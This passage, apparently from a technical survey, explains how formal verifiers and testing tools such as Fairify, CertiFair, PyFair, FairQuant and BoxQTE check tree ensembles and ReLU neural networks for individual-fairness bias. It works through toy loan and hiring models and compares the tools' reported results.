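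Masking did not make the RBF models for Adult and fraud detection fair, although the formula in the paper implies that it should have. If every support vector has p = 0, changing p multiplies the whole score by exp(−γp²), which can't change its sign. But scikit-learn, which John and colleagues used, also adds a constant to the score, and this is probably the cause. Suppose the support vectors contribute 1 in total and the constant is −0.8. At p = 0 the score is 0.2. At p = 1, with γ = 0.5 as in the masked models, the contribution shrinks to 0.61 and the score becomes −0.19, so the label changes even though p never varied in training.

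John and colleagues also ran 50,000 random tests on each of the six German Credit models. The tests found no bias instances, even in the two models where the verifier had found one. If the tests sampled the domain evenly, bias could still affect up to about 0.006% of inputs. A linear model with a small weight on the protected attribute can easily have a strip of affected inputs that thin.

### Why trees are different

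A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing one attribute with a threshold, and ends at a leaf that holds a label or a number. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. Random forests usually take a vote or an average, and gradient-boosted trees add up the numbers. The ensemble's score is constant within each box of inputs that reaches the same leaf in every tree, so a verifier can compare boxes instead of individual people.

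Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, give a toy loan model that is small enough to work through. Its inputs are income from 0 to 1,000, race coded 0 to 4 and age from 0 to 100. It has three trees:

- Tree 1 gives −0.02 for race codes 2 to 4. For codes 0 and 1 it gives −0.17 if income is below 300 and 0.85 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 0.70 for race codes 0 to 2 and 1.62 for codes 3 and 4 if income is below 600. For higher incomes it gives −0.19 to people under 50 and 1.75 to everyone else.
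- Tree 3 gives 0.72 to people under 50 and −1.30 to everyone else.

The applicant gets the loan if the total is above zero. Adding up the leaves shows that everyone under 50 gets it. For applicants aged 50 or over, the totals are:

| Income | Race 0–1 | Race 2 | Race 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | −0.77 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 300 to 599 | 0.25 | −0.62 | 0.30 |
| 600 or more | 1.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

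The model is biased against some races when the applicant is at least 50 and has an income below 600, a region that covers about 30% of the domain. Elsewhere, race changes the score, by as much as 1.07 points for some people under 50, but never the decision. In a linear model with continuous attributes, any effect of race on the score changes the decision for applicants close enough to the boundary. A tree ensemble's score changes in jumps, and its decision boundaries can lie only at the thresholds in its trees, so the boundaries for two groups can easily coincide over large parts of the domain.

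Verification is difficult because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of trees. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a bias instance in a tree ensemble is NP-hard. *OC-space* shows that many checks, including fairness, take time linear or quadratic in the number of leaf combinations that an ensemble can produce, but that number may be enormous.

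### Checking the neighbourhood of one person

Checking only people who appear in a dataset limits the work. Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, do this with abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a description of many inputs at once. For a 40-year-old with an income of 500, the description is a box with those two values fixed and race free to vary. In the toy model, inputs in this box can reach two leaves in tree 1, two in tree 2 and one in tree 3. The lowest possible total is −0.02 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 1.40, so race can't affect this applicant's decision. Ranzato and colleagues call the model stable for such a person.

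Boxes lose no precision on decision trees, because each split tests a single attribute. The exception is one-hot encoded categories, for which Ranzato and colleagues add the constraint that exactly one column is 1.

The FATT training method uses the verifier to guide training. It keeps a population of trees, mutates and recombines them, and favours those with the best combination of accuracy and fairness, where fairness is the share of people for whom the tree is stable. On average over five datasets, ordinary random forests were stable under changes to protected categories for 65% of the people in the test data, while FATT trees were stable for practically 100%. Average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.9%. Stability rose most on a health insurance dataset, from 8% to 99.99%, with gender and age group as the protected categories.

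Some of the gain came from making the models very simple. The FATT tree for German Credit has only two leaves and is 72% accurate, while calling every applicant a good risk would be 71% accurate. Ranzato and colleagues also trained ordinary single trees under the size limits that FATT had arrived at. On a stricter test that also let some numerical attributes vary slightly, this alone raised average stability from 52% to 70%, while accuracy fell by about one point.

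These percentages cover only people in the test data, so a tree can reach 100% and still have bias instances elsewhere in the domain.

### Fairness conditions that people can read

In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) verify fairness over the whole input domain and describe where the model is fair in short formulas. They were responding to an earlier verifier that gave only a yes-or-no answer for each model and found 2 of 40 fair. For the toy loan model, the formulas would be "income of 600 or more" and "age under 50". Anyone who meets either condition is safe from racial bias.

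Their method first computes a set of boxes that together contain every bias instance, and then looks for conditions that avoid all the boxes. Suppose there are two:

- Box A: 1 < x₁ ≤ 5 and 3 < x₂ ≤ 8
- Box B: 4 < x₁ ≤ 7 and 2 < x₂ ≤ 6

The algorithm begins with single inequalities taken from the edges of the boxes. Four of them avoid both boxes: x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ > 7, x₂ ≤ 2 and x₂ > 8. The inequality x₁ > 5 fails because it overlaps box B, and x₂ > 6 fails because it overlaps box A. Together they avoid both boxes, so the second round adds the condition "x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6". Later rounds produce longer conditions. The user can stop after any round, and every condition found so far is still a proof. If the algorithm runs to the end, the conditions cover everything outside the boxes, but the boxes may be larger than necessary, so some fair inputs can remain uncertified.

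Calzavara and colleagues tested random forests of up to 13 trees with sex as the protected attribute. They measured how many inputs fell inside the boxes, first among real test records and then among 100,000 random inputs. For the largest forests the shares were:

| Dataset | Test records | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German Credit | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Health insurance | 2.0% | 25.9% |

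The forest trained on the Adult census dataset appears almost free of bias on people like those in the census, but much more biased across the whole input domain, which includes many unlikely combinations of attributes. A certified share therefore means little unless readers know which set of inputs it was measured on.

The same difference affects how readable the results are. On Adult, the ten most useful conditions covered around 90% of the test records that the method could prove fair, but the top twenty covered only about 30% of the random inputs it could prove fair. Six rounds took about half an hour on the largest Adult forest, and running time grew exponentially with model size.

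### Measuring how much bias there is

Zhao and colleagues measure the biased share of the domain directly. Their tool, BoxQTE, uses a solver to find pairs of boxes that have different labels and contain a bias instance. For each pair, it computes which part of the first box can reach the second by a change in protected attributes. It then adds up the volumes of these parts, counting overlaps once.

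BoxQTE gives bounds on the fair share before the run ends. If it has finished checking boxes that cover 60% of the domain and has found bias in 10% of the domain, the fair share is between 50% and 90%. The bounds tighten as it checks more boxes.

Zhao and colleagues ran BoxQTE on boosted ensembles of 50 trees, each at most three questions deep. It computed the exact share in all 25 of their test settings, in 131 seconds on average. Three versions of a method adapted from neural networks, which repeatedly splits the domain until it finds fair regions, finished 5, 9 and 6 of the 25 within ten minutes. For ordinary attribute flips, the fair shares were:

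| Dataset | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.64% | 100% | 100% |
| Bank Marketing | 91.83% | – | – |
| COMPAS | – | 97.15% | 98.54% |
| German Credit | 99.96% | – | 97.81% |
| Law school records | – | 99.91% | 100% |

(The paper's own list of these shares labels the two race figures for COMPAS and the law school data "age", but its description of the experiments gives race as the protected attribute.)

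The three entries of 100% are no-bias certificates. BoxQTE produced each in under a tenth of a second, which suggests that the trees made little or no use of those attributes. The other figures are shares of the domain by volume, so the Bank Marketing result does not mean that age affects the prediction for 8% of the bank's clients.

Knowing where the bias lies also makes it easy to generate bias instances. In the German Credit model, age affects the prediction in only 0.04% of the input domain. Themis, the random testing tool, found 12 bias instances there in an hour, and the best of three more sophisticated testing tools found 1,930. BoxQTE mapped the biased regions and drew almost a million instances from them in 32 seconds. On the law school model with race as the protected attribute, two of the four testing tools found no bias instances in an hour.

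Larger ensembles have too many boxes for an exact calculation. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead use a tool called XCount to estimate the number of affected regions. In their experiments, they set XCount to come within 10% of the true count with 90% confidence. It finished 1,552 of 3,194 test cases within half an hour each, against 721 for the next best tool, but it solved fewer than half of the cases with more than 400 thresholds.

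XCount's results are not directly comparable with the shares above. It counts a region if changing the protected attribute moves the score by more than a chosen amount, even if the label stays the same. In the toy loan model, it could include people under 50, all of whom get the loan. It also counts every region equally, whatever its size. The counts are more useful for comparing similar models. When Naik and colleagues trained ensembles on Adult with increasingly strong penalties for complexity, the number of affected regions fell while accuracy hardly changed.

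## Searching neural networks with constraint solvers

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Once a solver has fixed every neuron in both copies of the network as on or off, only linear conditions remain. These are easy to solve, but the number of on/off combinations makes the search hard.

### Splitting the hiring network into cases

Two copies of the toy hiring network have four neurons between them, an h₁ and an h₂ for the woman and the same for the man, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. But h₁ is on for every applicant, so only the two copies of h₂ need splitting. That leaves four cases:

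| Woman's h₂ | Man's h₂ | Woman's output | Man's output | Bias instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ | 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ + 0.1 | none |
| off | on | 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ | 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ − 0.6 | 1 |
| on | on | 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ | 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ − 0.6 | 5 |
| on | off | – | – | impossible case |

The last case can't occur, because the man's weighted sum in h₂ is always 0.7 higher than the woman's. In the first case both outputs are positive, so both people get the job. When both copies of h₂ are on, the man's output is 0.6 below the woman's, and the labels differ exactly when

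0 < 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ ≤ 0.6.

An interview score of 1 with three years' experience gives 0.12, which is the pair worked out by hand earlier. Four other profiles in this case also meet the condition. The sixth bias instance, a score of 1 with no experience, comes from the second case.

A solver looking for a bias instance can stop at the first case that has a solution, but to certify the network it must rule out all four. Each additional neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, which leads to the worst case of 2ⁿ described earlier.

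*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains how an ordinary SMT solver searches the on/off combinations of a network's neurons. One part of the solver sets each neuron to on or off, and another part, the simplex method for linear inequalities, checks whether those settings can all hold at once. In the worst case, simplex has to run for every combination. The algorithm in *Reluplex* (2017) delays choosing between on and off. It keeps a trial value for every quantity in the network and temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs don't work. Many neurons never need splitting, though the worst case is still exponential.

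### Writing a ReLU as inequalities

Mixed-integer solvers need each ReLU in the form of linear inequalities. Let z be the neuron's weighted sum, y its output, and l and u a lower and an upper limit on z. A yes-or-no variable a is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) is then:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
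- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the second and fourth lines force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. This is usually called the big-M encoding, after the constants (here l and u) that switch off a constraint when it shouldn't apply. A neuron whose z can't change sign, such as h₁, needs no variable a.

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear problem it can solve quickly. This relaxed problem includes every real pair, but also false ones. In the toy network, a woman's z in h₂ runs from −1 to 1.8. A woman with a score of 1 and no experience has z = −0.2, so her h₂ is 0 and her output is 0.4. With a fractional a, her h₂ can be as high as 0.51 and her output as low as −0.11, so the relaxed network can reject her. The solver then splits the problem into two smaller ones, with a = 0 and a = 1, and relaxes the remaining neurons in each. If a relaxed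 problem has no solution, the solver can discard that branch. This method is called branch and bound, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows that Reluplex is a special case of it.

Sometimes the first relaxation is enough to certify that there is no bias. For interview scores of 3 and above, the relaxed toy network's output is at least 0.97 for women and at least 0.4 for men, so everyone gets the job and the solver can certify this range without splitting any neurons.

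The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the big-M encoding is compact, with one yes-or-no variable per neuron, but that its relaxation can be very loose, especially if the constants l and u are poorly chosen. If the user had supplied limits of −100 and 100 for h₂, the relaxation would have allowed an h₂ of 49.9 for the woman with a score of 1 and no experience.

An unfinished run of a mixed-integer solver still has some value. Benussi and colleagues use such a solver to look for the largest difference in output between two similar people. It provides an upper limit on that difference throughout the search, so a user who stops early has a valid guarantee, though perhaps a weak one.

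### How Fairify shrinks the problem

Biswas and Rajan found that the SMT solver failed on the plain two-copy formula for nearly all their networks. Splitting the input domain into regions did not help on its own, because the solver still had to handle the whole network in every region. Fairify therefore combines splitting with pruning, which removes neurons that have no effect in a given region.

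The user sets a maximum size, and Fairify cuts every attribute with a wider range into pieces of that size. Biswas and Rajan used a size of 100 for the Bank Marketing and German Credit networks, which gave 510 and 201 regions, and a size of 10 for the Adult networks, which gave 16,000. The tool checks the regions one by one in random order. A bias instance in any region proves the network biased, while a no-bias certificate requires a proof for every region.

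Partitioning must not split the protected attribute. Dividing the toy domain by sex would put only women in one region and only men in the other. Neither region would contain a pair, so both would pass, and the network would get a certificate despite its six bias instances. Relaxed attributes have the same problem. With a tolerance of five years and a cut at age 40, no region contains both a 38-year-old and a 42-year-old. Fairify's partitioning algorithm, as printed, leaves relaxed attributes whole but makes no exception for protected ones. This is harmless for sex or race, whose few values fit into a single piece, but a user who protected age in years could get a false certificate.

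In sound pruning, Fairify computes the highest and lowest weighted sum each neuron can have in each region. To get the highest, it takes the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom of the range for inputs with negative ones. If the highest sum is zero or less, the neuron is off throughout the region and Fairify deletes it. If the lowest sum is zero or more, the neuron is always on, and Fairify replaces the ReLU with the plain sum.

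In the toy network, applicants with a score of 4 or 5 and no experience give h₂ a sum of at most −0.2 × 4 + 0.7 = −0.1, so h₂ outputs 0 and all of them get the job. For applicants with a score of 1 or 2 and at least three years' experience, the sum is at least −0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.8, so h₂ is always active and the solver has only one linear case to check.

Fairify then uses the solver to check whether each neuron that is still unsettled can have a positive weighted sum, given the range of every neuron in the previous layer. Biswas and Rajan report that this finds more inactive neurons. Interval bounds are already exact for a single weighted sum over independent ranges, so the solver can find more only if it starts from tighter ranges than the first step used, for example by using the fact that a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

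Neither step changes the network's output anywhere in the region, so a proof about the pruned network is also a proof about the original.

**Heuristic pruning.** If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify removes more neurons on weaker evidence. It runs the network on 1,000 random valid inputs and deletes the neurons that never switch on and whose values are very small compared with those of active neurons. But a neuron that stays off for all 1,000 inputs may switch on for another, so the pruned network can classify inputs differently, and a proof about it doesn't carry over to the original. Without h₂, for example, the toy network would hire everyone and pass the fairness check.

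Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead, since it was as accurate as the original in their tests. But the pruning differs between regions, so the software would need to pick the right version for each applicant. Bias instances from a heuristically pruned network are less of a problem, because running the original network on both people shows whether it also treats them differently.

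Few of Fairify's results depend on heuristic pruning. Across the 25 networks, Fairify tried 3,020 regions, resorted to heuristic pruning in 182 and got an answer in 48 of those.

### What Fairify found

The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. Most came from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets and models, and the rest from earlier research. The 19 biased and six undecided verdicts came from runs of 30 minutes per network. Biswas and Rajan then doubled the time limits and used smaller regions for the six undecided networks. Fairify found bias in three of them and left the other three undecided.

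The smaller regions probably helped as much as the extra time. On one Adult network, AC4, sound pruning removed 67% of the neurons per region on average when the regions were larger, and Fairify settled none of them. With smaller regions, pruning removed 92%, and the solver found bias in 15 of the 24 regions it tried.

Kim and colleagues showed that all 25 networks have bias instances, so better solvers would not have produced no-bias certificates. Ordinary training does nothing to make the groups' decision boundaries coincide.

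Fairify keeps going after it finds the first bias instance, and the results for individual regions say much more than the overall verdict. All four of these networks count as biased:

| Network | Regions | Tried | Proved fair | Bias found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC4 (German Credit) | 201 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 0 |
| GC3 (German Credit) | 201 | 201 | 6 | 195 | 0 |
| AC1 (Adult) | 16,000 | 29 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
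| AC5 (Adult) | 16,000 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

GC3 and GC4 are almost the same size, with 23 and 24 neurons, and the protected attribute is sex in both. The region results show that GC4's bias is confined to two regions, so a developer could inspect or retrain the model there, or send applicants in those regions to a human. One of GC4's 201 answers came from a heuristically pruned network, so the developer should recheck that region first. GC4 is only 71% accurate, which is about what a model would score by approving everyone. If it approves nearly everyone, it has few chances to treat two people differently.

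The 195 regions of GC3 are harder to interpret because a single bias instance marks a whole region as biased, even if everyone else in it gets equal treatment. When Kim and colleagues reran Fairify on GC3 with age as the protected attribute, it found bias in 194 regions and proved 3% of the domain fair. Their own tool divided the domain more finely and proved 58% fair.

Fairify settled very little of the domain for the Adult networks. On AC1 it settled 23 of 16,000 regions, or 0.14%, and its best result on any Adult network was 4.6%. The finding of bias is solid, but we can't tell from these results how common the bias is or where most of it lies. The bias instances can also be odd. The example that Biswas and Rajan print, from AC3, is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

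### CertiFair's complete verifier

Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, present a verifier that is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. It joins two copies of the classifier, much like the dual network but with separate inputs for every attribute of both people, and gives the result to an existing verifier called PeregriNN. This tool replaces each unsettled ReLU with three inequalities:

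y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, they enclose a triangle, which is the same set of values that the big-M encoding allows when a can be fractional. If no pair satisfies the relaxed conditions, there is no bias instance. If some pair does, PeregriNN refines the approximation and searches again until it finds a real bias instance or rules out every possibility. The search is complete, meaning that it eventually ends with the right answer, but it may take longer than the user is able to wait.

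The paper's formula for the set of violations mistakenly requires each attribute to differ by strictly less than its threshold. With a threshold of zero for unprotected attributes, no pair would qualify and every network would pass. The paper's earlier definition of similarity uses "at most", and the software probably does too, since the ordinary networks scored low.

Khedr and Shoukry divide the domain into one region for each combination of categorical values and report the share of regions without a bias instance. They tested small networks, with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons each. Some had ordinary training and others had a penalty for unfairness added to the training objective. For attribute flips, the shares were:

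| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German Credit | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law school records | 34.16% | 70.10% |

The 100% for COMPAS is a no-bias certificate for the whole domain. Achieving it lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 65.1%. The 1.77% for the ordinary Adult network may make the network seem more biased than it is, because a region fails if it contains even one bias instance.

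The verifier also handled queries that relaxed the numerical attributes. A relaxed query cannot be easier to pass than a plain attribute flip, yet the ordinary Adult network passed the relaxed query in 6.40% of regions, compared with 1.77% for the flip. The two runs probably used different domains or protected attributes.

A network trained on the Adult dataset with the fairness penalty passed the relaxed query in every region. As shown earlier, a classifier fails a relaxed query if its label depends at all on a relaxed attribute that varies continuously. So if the regions covered the full numerical ranges, this network's decisions depend only on categories such as education and marital status, and not on age, working hours or any other relaxed attribute, which may be undesirable. Its accuracy was 82.3%, compared with 84.6% for the ordinary network.

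Khedr and Shoukry also compared their global check with a local one that covers only inputs near the training records, using four Adult networks trained to be fair around those records. Two of the four had no violations near any record, but only 66% and 57% of their regions passed the global check. These were relaxed queries, so some failures may reflect ordinary decision boundaries rather than bias. Even so, a clean result near the training records doesn't extend to the rest of the domain.

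### PyFair's search along paths

PyFair, the tool that Huang and colleagues built around the dual network, uses concolic testing, which combines concrete runs with symbolic conditions. A path in PyFair is the list of on-or-off outcomes that an input produces. The tool runs the dual network on an actual pair, records the conditions that the pair met, reverses one of them and uses an SMT solver to search for a pair that fits the new list. It then repeats the process with that pair.

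On the toy network, PyFair might start with a man and a woman who both scored 5 and have no experience. Both copies of h₂ are off and both people get the job. PyFair could then reverse the condition on the man's h₂ and find a pair with a score of 5 and one year's experience. His h₂ is on, hers is off, and both still get the job. Next, PyFair could keep both copies of h₂ in those states but require the man's output to be zero or less. The only pair that fits has a score of 1 and no experience, and it is a bias instance.

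PyFair must check every path before it can issue a no-bias certificate. Huang and colleagues stress in the 2026 revision of their paper that a run that stops earlier is inconclusive, even if it has found no bias instances.

Huang and colleagues first tried a simpler search on Fairify's 25 networks. The search takes one person from the dataset, keeps the unprotected attributes fixed and looks for a protected value that changes the predicted label. With up to 1,500 people per network, it found bias in 23 of the 25, including five that Fairify had left undecided in its 30-minute runs. It missed the bias that Fairify had found in GC4.

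The time limits were not comparable, though. The simpler search took 33 seconds on some networks but ten hours on BM4, a Bank Marketing network, and more than 14 hours on GC4 without finding anything. A solver also seems unnecessary for this task when the protected attribute has only a few values. If sex has two values, running the network 3,000 times would check the same 1,500 people almost instantly.

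The dual network is more useful because it also lets the unprotected attributes vary. Huang and colleagues applied it to the 17 Adult and German Credit networks, with several protected attributes at once, and found bias in 15. Some searches took about ten seconds, and one took more than 11 hours. The method again found nothing in GC4, after 2,091 solver queries, and it timed out on GC5. Other tools found bias instances in both networks, so neither result is evidence of fairness.

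ADF and EIDIG are testing methods that reduce a network's bias by generating bias instances, correcting their labels and adding some of them to the training data. In the Adult network that Huang and colleagues started from, randomly changing protected attributes changed the label for 9.33% of sampled people. Retraining with ADF lowered this to 2.61%, and retraining with two versions of EIDIG lowered it to 1.00% and 1.24%. PyFair still found a bias instance in each of the three retrained networks, after searches of between four and seven hours, though the nonzero sampled rates had already shown that some bias remained.

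To test whether PyFair could produce certificates, Huang and colleagues took the five German Credit networks and set every weight leading out of the age input to zero. Anyone inspecting the weights can see that age then can't affect the output. With a limit of 30 minutes per network, PyFair certified GC4 in 40 seconds and GC3 in 1,798 seconds, two seconds under the limit. It could not decide GC1, GC2 and GC5, which have between 64 and 138 neurons, in the time allowed.

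These cases should have been easy because, with the weights at zero, both copies of the network do the same calculations on the same numbers, so every neuron matches its counterpart in the other copy. PyFair doesn't use this symmetry. It treats the copies as separate networks and needs solver queries to establish that their outputs can't differ.

### Where the searches run out of time

A network's neuron count is a poor predictor of how long a solver will need. BM4 has 318 neurons, the most of the 25 networks Fairify was tested on, but sound pruning removed 91% of them in an average region, leaving about 29. AC11 has 40 neurons, and pruning removed 11%, leaving about 36. Fairify found bias in BM4 but hit the time limit in every region it tried on AC11. This is probably because of depth. Interval bounds ignore how neurons' values are related, so they get looser with every layer, and fewer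 neurons in the later layers can be proved always active or always inactive. Biswas and Rajan report that Fairify does worst on networks that are both deep and wide.

CertiFair is limited instead by needing a region for every combination of categories. Khedr and Shoukry acknowledge that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of categorical attributes. PyFair is limited by the number of paths, and could barely handle them on a fair network with 23 neurons.

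All three are much better at finding bias than at ruling it out. Kim and colleagues joined two copies of a network and passed them to α,β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, which found bias instances within seconds but was not effective at certifying fairness. The choice of solver makes some difference. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used a mixed-integer solver on 20 of Fairify's networks and found more bias instances than Fairify did in 17 of them, but they also report certifying two networks in which Fairify had found bias.

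Kim and colleagues also ran Fairify on seven new COMPAS networks. It found bias in the smallest, which had 24 neurons, and in none of the others. On the networks with 90, 124 and 600 neurons, it ran for the full 30 minutes without settling any region. It spent the entire time pruning the network with 2,000 neurons, and it ran out of memory before checking anything on those with 4,000 and 10,000. Yet each bias instance made up 0.16% of the COMPAS domain in these tests, which implies that the domain held only about 625 pairs, few enough for a short script to check them all.

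## Proving regions fair with bounds on the output

A verifier can avoid the slow search through on/off combinations by computing limits on the output instead of each applicant's exact output. For a whole region of inputs, it works out the lowest and highest output the network could give and compares both with the cutoff of zero. If the lowest possible output is above zero for both women and men, everyone in the region gets the job, so the region contains no bias instance.

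### Pushing a range through the network

The simplest way to get limits is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. In the toy hiring network, women have interview scores x₁ from 1 to 5 and experience x₃ from 0 to 5 years. The calculation has three steps:

1. The weighted sum in h₁ is 2x₁ + 1.2x₃, so h₁ lies between 2 and 16.
2. The weighted sum in h₂ is −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₃, which lies between −1 and 1.8. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.8.
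3. The output is 0.2h₁ − h₂. It is at least 0.2 × 2 − 1.8 = −1.4 and at most 0.2 × 16 − 0 = 3.2.

Women's actual outputs run from −0.2 to 2.52. The computed range is an over-approximation, which means it always contains the actual outputs but can be wider. It contains them because every step allows for the most extreme values, so a proof based on the range's limits is sound. If the limits fall on both sides of zero, the network may be either fair or biased.

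The range is wide because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. An output of −1.4 would require the same applicant to have no experience when the network computes h₁ and five years' experience when it computes h₂.

Symbolic bounds reduce this error by carrying formulas in x₁ and x₃ through the network and putting in numbers only at the end. The difficulty is a neuron like h₂, whose weighted sum z can be negative or positive. If z lies between l and u, two parallel lines enclose the ReLU:

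u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

For women, l is −1 and u is 1.8, so both lines have a slope of about 0.643. Subtracting them from 0.2h₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ gives limits on the output:

0.528x₁ − 0.017x₃ − 0.643 ≤ o ≤ 0.528x₁ − 0.017x₃.

Experience raises both h₁ and h₂, and the two effects nearly cancel in the output. Women's outputs must therefore lie between −0.2 and 2.64, which is close to the actual range. The same calculation for men gives −0.8 to 2.37, and their actual outputs run from −0.8 to 2.24.

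### One pass for each group

FairQuant, the verifier that Kim and colleagues built, computes symbolic bounds once for each protected group. With two groups, four combinations of signs are conclusive:

| Women's outputs | Men's outputs | Verdict on the region |
|---|---|---|
| all above zero | all above zero | certified fair |
| all below zero | all below zero | certified fair |
| all above zero | all below zero | falsified: every pair is biased |
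| all below zero | all above zero | falsified: every pair is biased |

Any other combination leaves the region undecided. That is the result for the toy network's whole domain, since both ranges include zero.

FairQuant then cuts the region in two and tries again. Smaller regions give tighter limits, partly because more neurons are always on or always off within them. To choose which attribute to cut, it estimates how much each unprotected attribute could change the output. The estimate is the attribute's largest gradient (the change in output for each one-unit increase in the attribute) multiplied by the width of its range. In the toy network, the interview score has a range of width 4 and a gradient between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on whether h₂ is on, so its estimate is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The estimate for experience is 0.24 × 5 = 1.2, so Kim and colleagues cut the interview score into 1–3 and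 4–5.

For scores of 4 and 5, women's outputs lie between 1.49 and 2.65 and men's between 1.0 and 2.36. Everyone with these scores gets the job, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs. Scores of 1 to 3 remain undecided. Separating the score of 3 from the scores of 1 and 2 certifies another 6 pairs, bringing the certified share to 60%.

The certified share is a lower bound on the true figure, which is 80%, and further cuts bring it closer. Kim and colleagues stop their example at this point, but the remaining 12 pairs are easy to finish:

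- **Score 2, up to three years' experience:** everyone gets the job, which certifies 4 pairs.
- **Score 1, four or five years:** everyone is rejected, which certifies 2 pairs.
- **Score 2, four or five years:** only women get the job, which falsifies 2 pairs.
- **Score 1, one to three years:** only women get the job, which falsifies 3 pairs.
- **Score 1, no experience:** the man's output is exactly 0, so it is neither above nor below zero, and the pair stays undecided.

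The final shares are 80% certified, 17% falsified and 3% undecided. The undecided pair is biased, which FairQuant fails to detect, but it does not wrongly certify the pair as fair.

Real domains have too many possible regions for FairQuant to keep cutting until every region is settled. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues stopped cutting a region after 20 cuts, when it made up about a millionth of the domain. They also tested up to ten random pairs in any region that had been cut at least 15 times. If one of those pairs was a bias instance, FairQuant recorded it and left the rest of the region undecided.

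The size of a region can also depend on how the tool measures it. The worked example counts pairs, but the paper's pseudocode multiplies the widths of the ranges. By width, scores of 4 to 5 span one of four units, which is 25% of the domain instead of 40%, and the single score of 3 has zero width. Each bias instance in the COMPAS networks adds 0.16% to the falsified share, so the software probably counts values. For attributes with many values, the two measures give similar results.

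### FairQuant's results

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and seven new ones trained on COMPAS, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. FairQuant always finished in time:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | FairQuant's time | Certified by FairQuant | Certified by Fairify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 0.4–71 seconds | 84–96% | 1–77% |
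| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 0.3–32 seconds | 33–99.8% | 0–99% |
| Adult, sex | 12 | 10–200 | 1 second–8 minutes | 19–91% | 0–0.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0.01–101 seconds | 97–98% | 0–80% |

Every network had bias instances, so these results are partial certificates rather than no-bias certificates for a whole domain. They are much more informative than the verdict "biased", which is all that α,β-CROWN gives once it finds a bias instance.

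The COMPAS results make FairQuant look more scalable than it is. It handled 10,000 neurons in under two minutes, but the domain contained only about 625 pairs. In a region with a single pair, every input has a fixed value, so the output bounds are exact regardless of network size. In all seven networks, the falsified share equals the number of bias instances multiplied by one pair's share of the domain, so FairQuant seems to have isolated each biased pair and left nothing undecided.

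The Adult and German Credit networks are a harder test. They take 13 and 20 inputs, so 20 cuts allow only one or two per attribute on average, and the regions remain large. On AC5, an Adult network with 128 hidden neurons, FairQuant certified 19% of the domain and left the rest undecided. FairQuant certified 80% for a network with 100 neurons in one layer and 33% for one with 50, so the number of neurons alone doesn't explain these results.

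Some of the high shares are also less impressive than they appear. FairQuant certified 99.8% of the domain for GC5, a German Credit network that is 69% accurate, about as accurate as approving everyone. FairQuant can easily certify a network that gives almost everyone the same label, because few regions contain a decision boundary.

### Regions that a decision boundary crosses

FairQuant certifies a region only if everyone in it gets the same label. Suppose experience varies continuously and an employer hires anyone with more than 3.5 years of it, regardless of sex. In a region from three to four years, some people of each sex are hired and others aren't. The output range for each sex therefore includes zero, and FairQuant can't certify the region, although it contains no bias instance. Smaller regions reduce the undecided share but rarely eliminate it. An undecided share of 10% may therefore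 consist mostly of biased pairs or mostly of fair pairs near an ordinary decision boundary.

An earlier tool, Libra, avoids this problem by working backwards from each decision. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender that rejects people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. Age is the protected attribute, so Libra works out which inputs lead to each decision and then removes age from both descriptions. Rejections occur at amounts above 10,000, and approvals occur at every amount. The descriptions overlap above 10,000, where two people who ask for the same amount can get different answers because of their age.

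If the lender instead rejected everyone who asked for more than 10,000, regardless of age, the two sets of amounts would not overlap. Libra could then certify the whole domain, even though a decision boundary runs through it.

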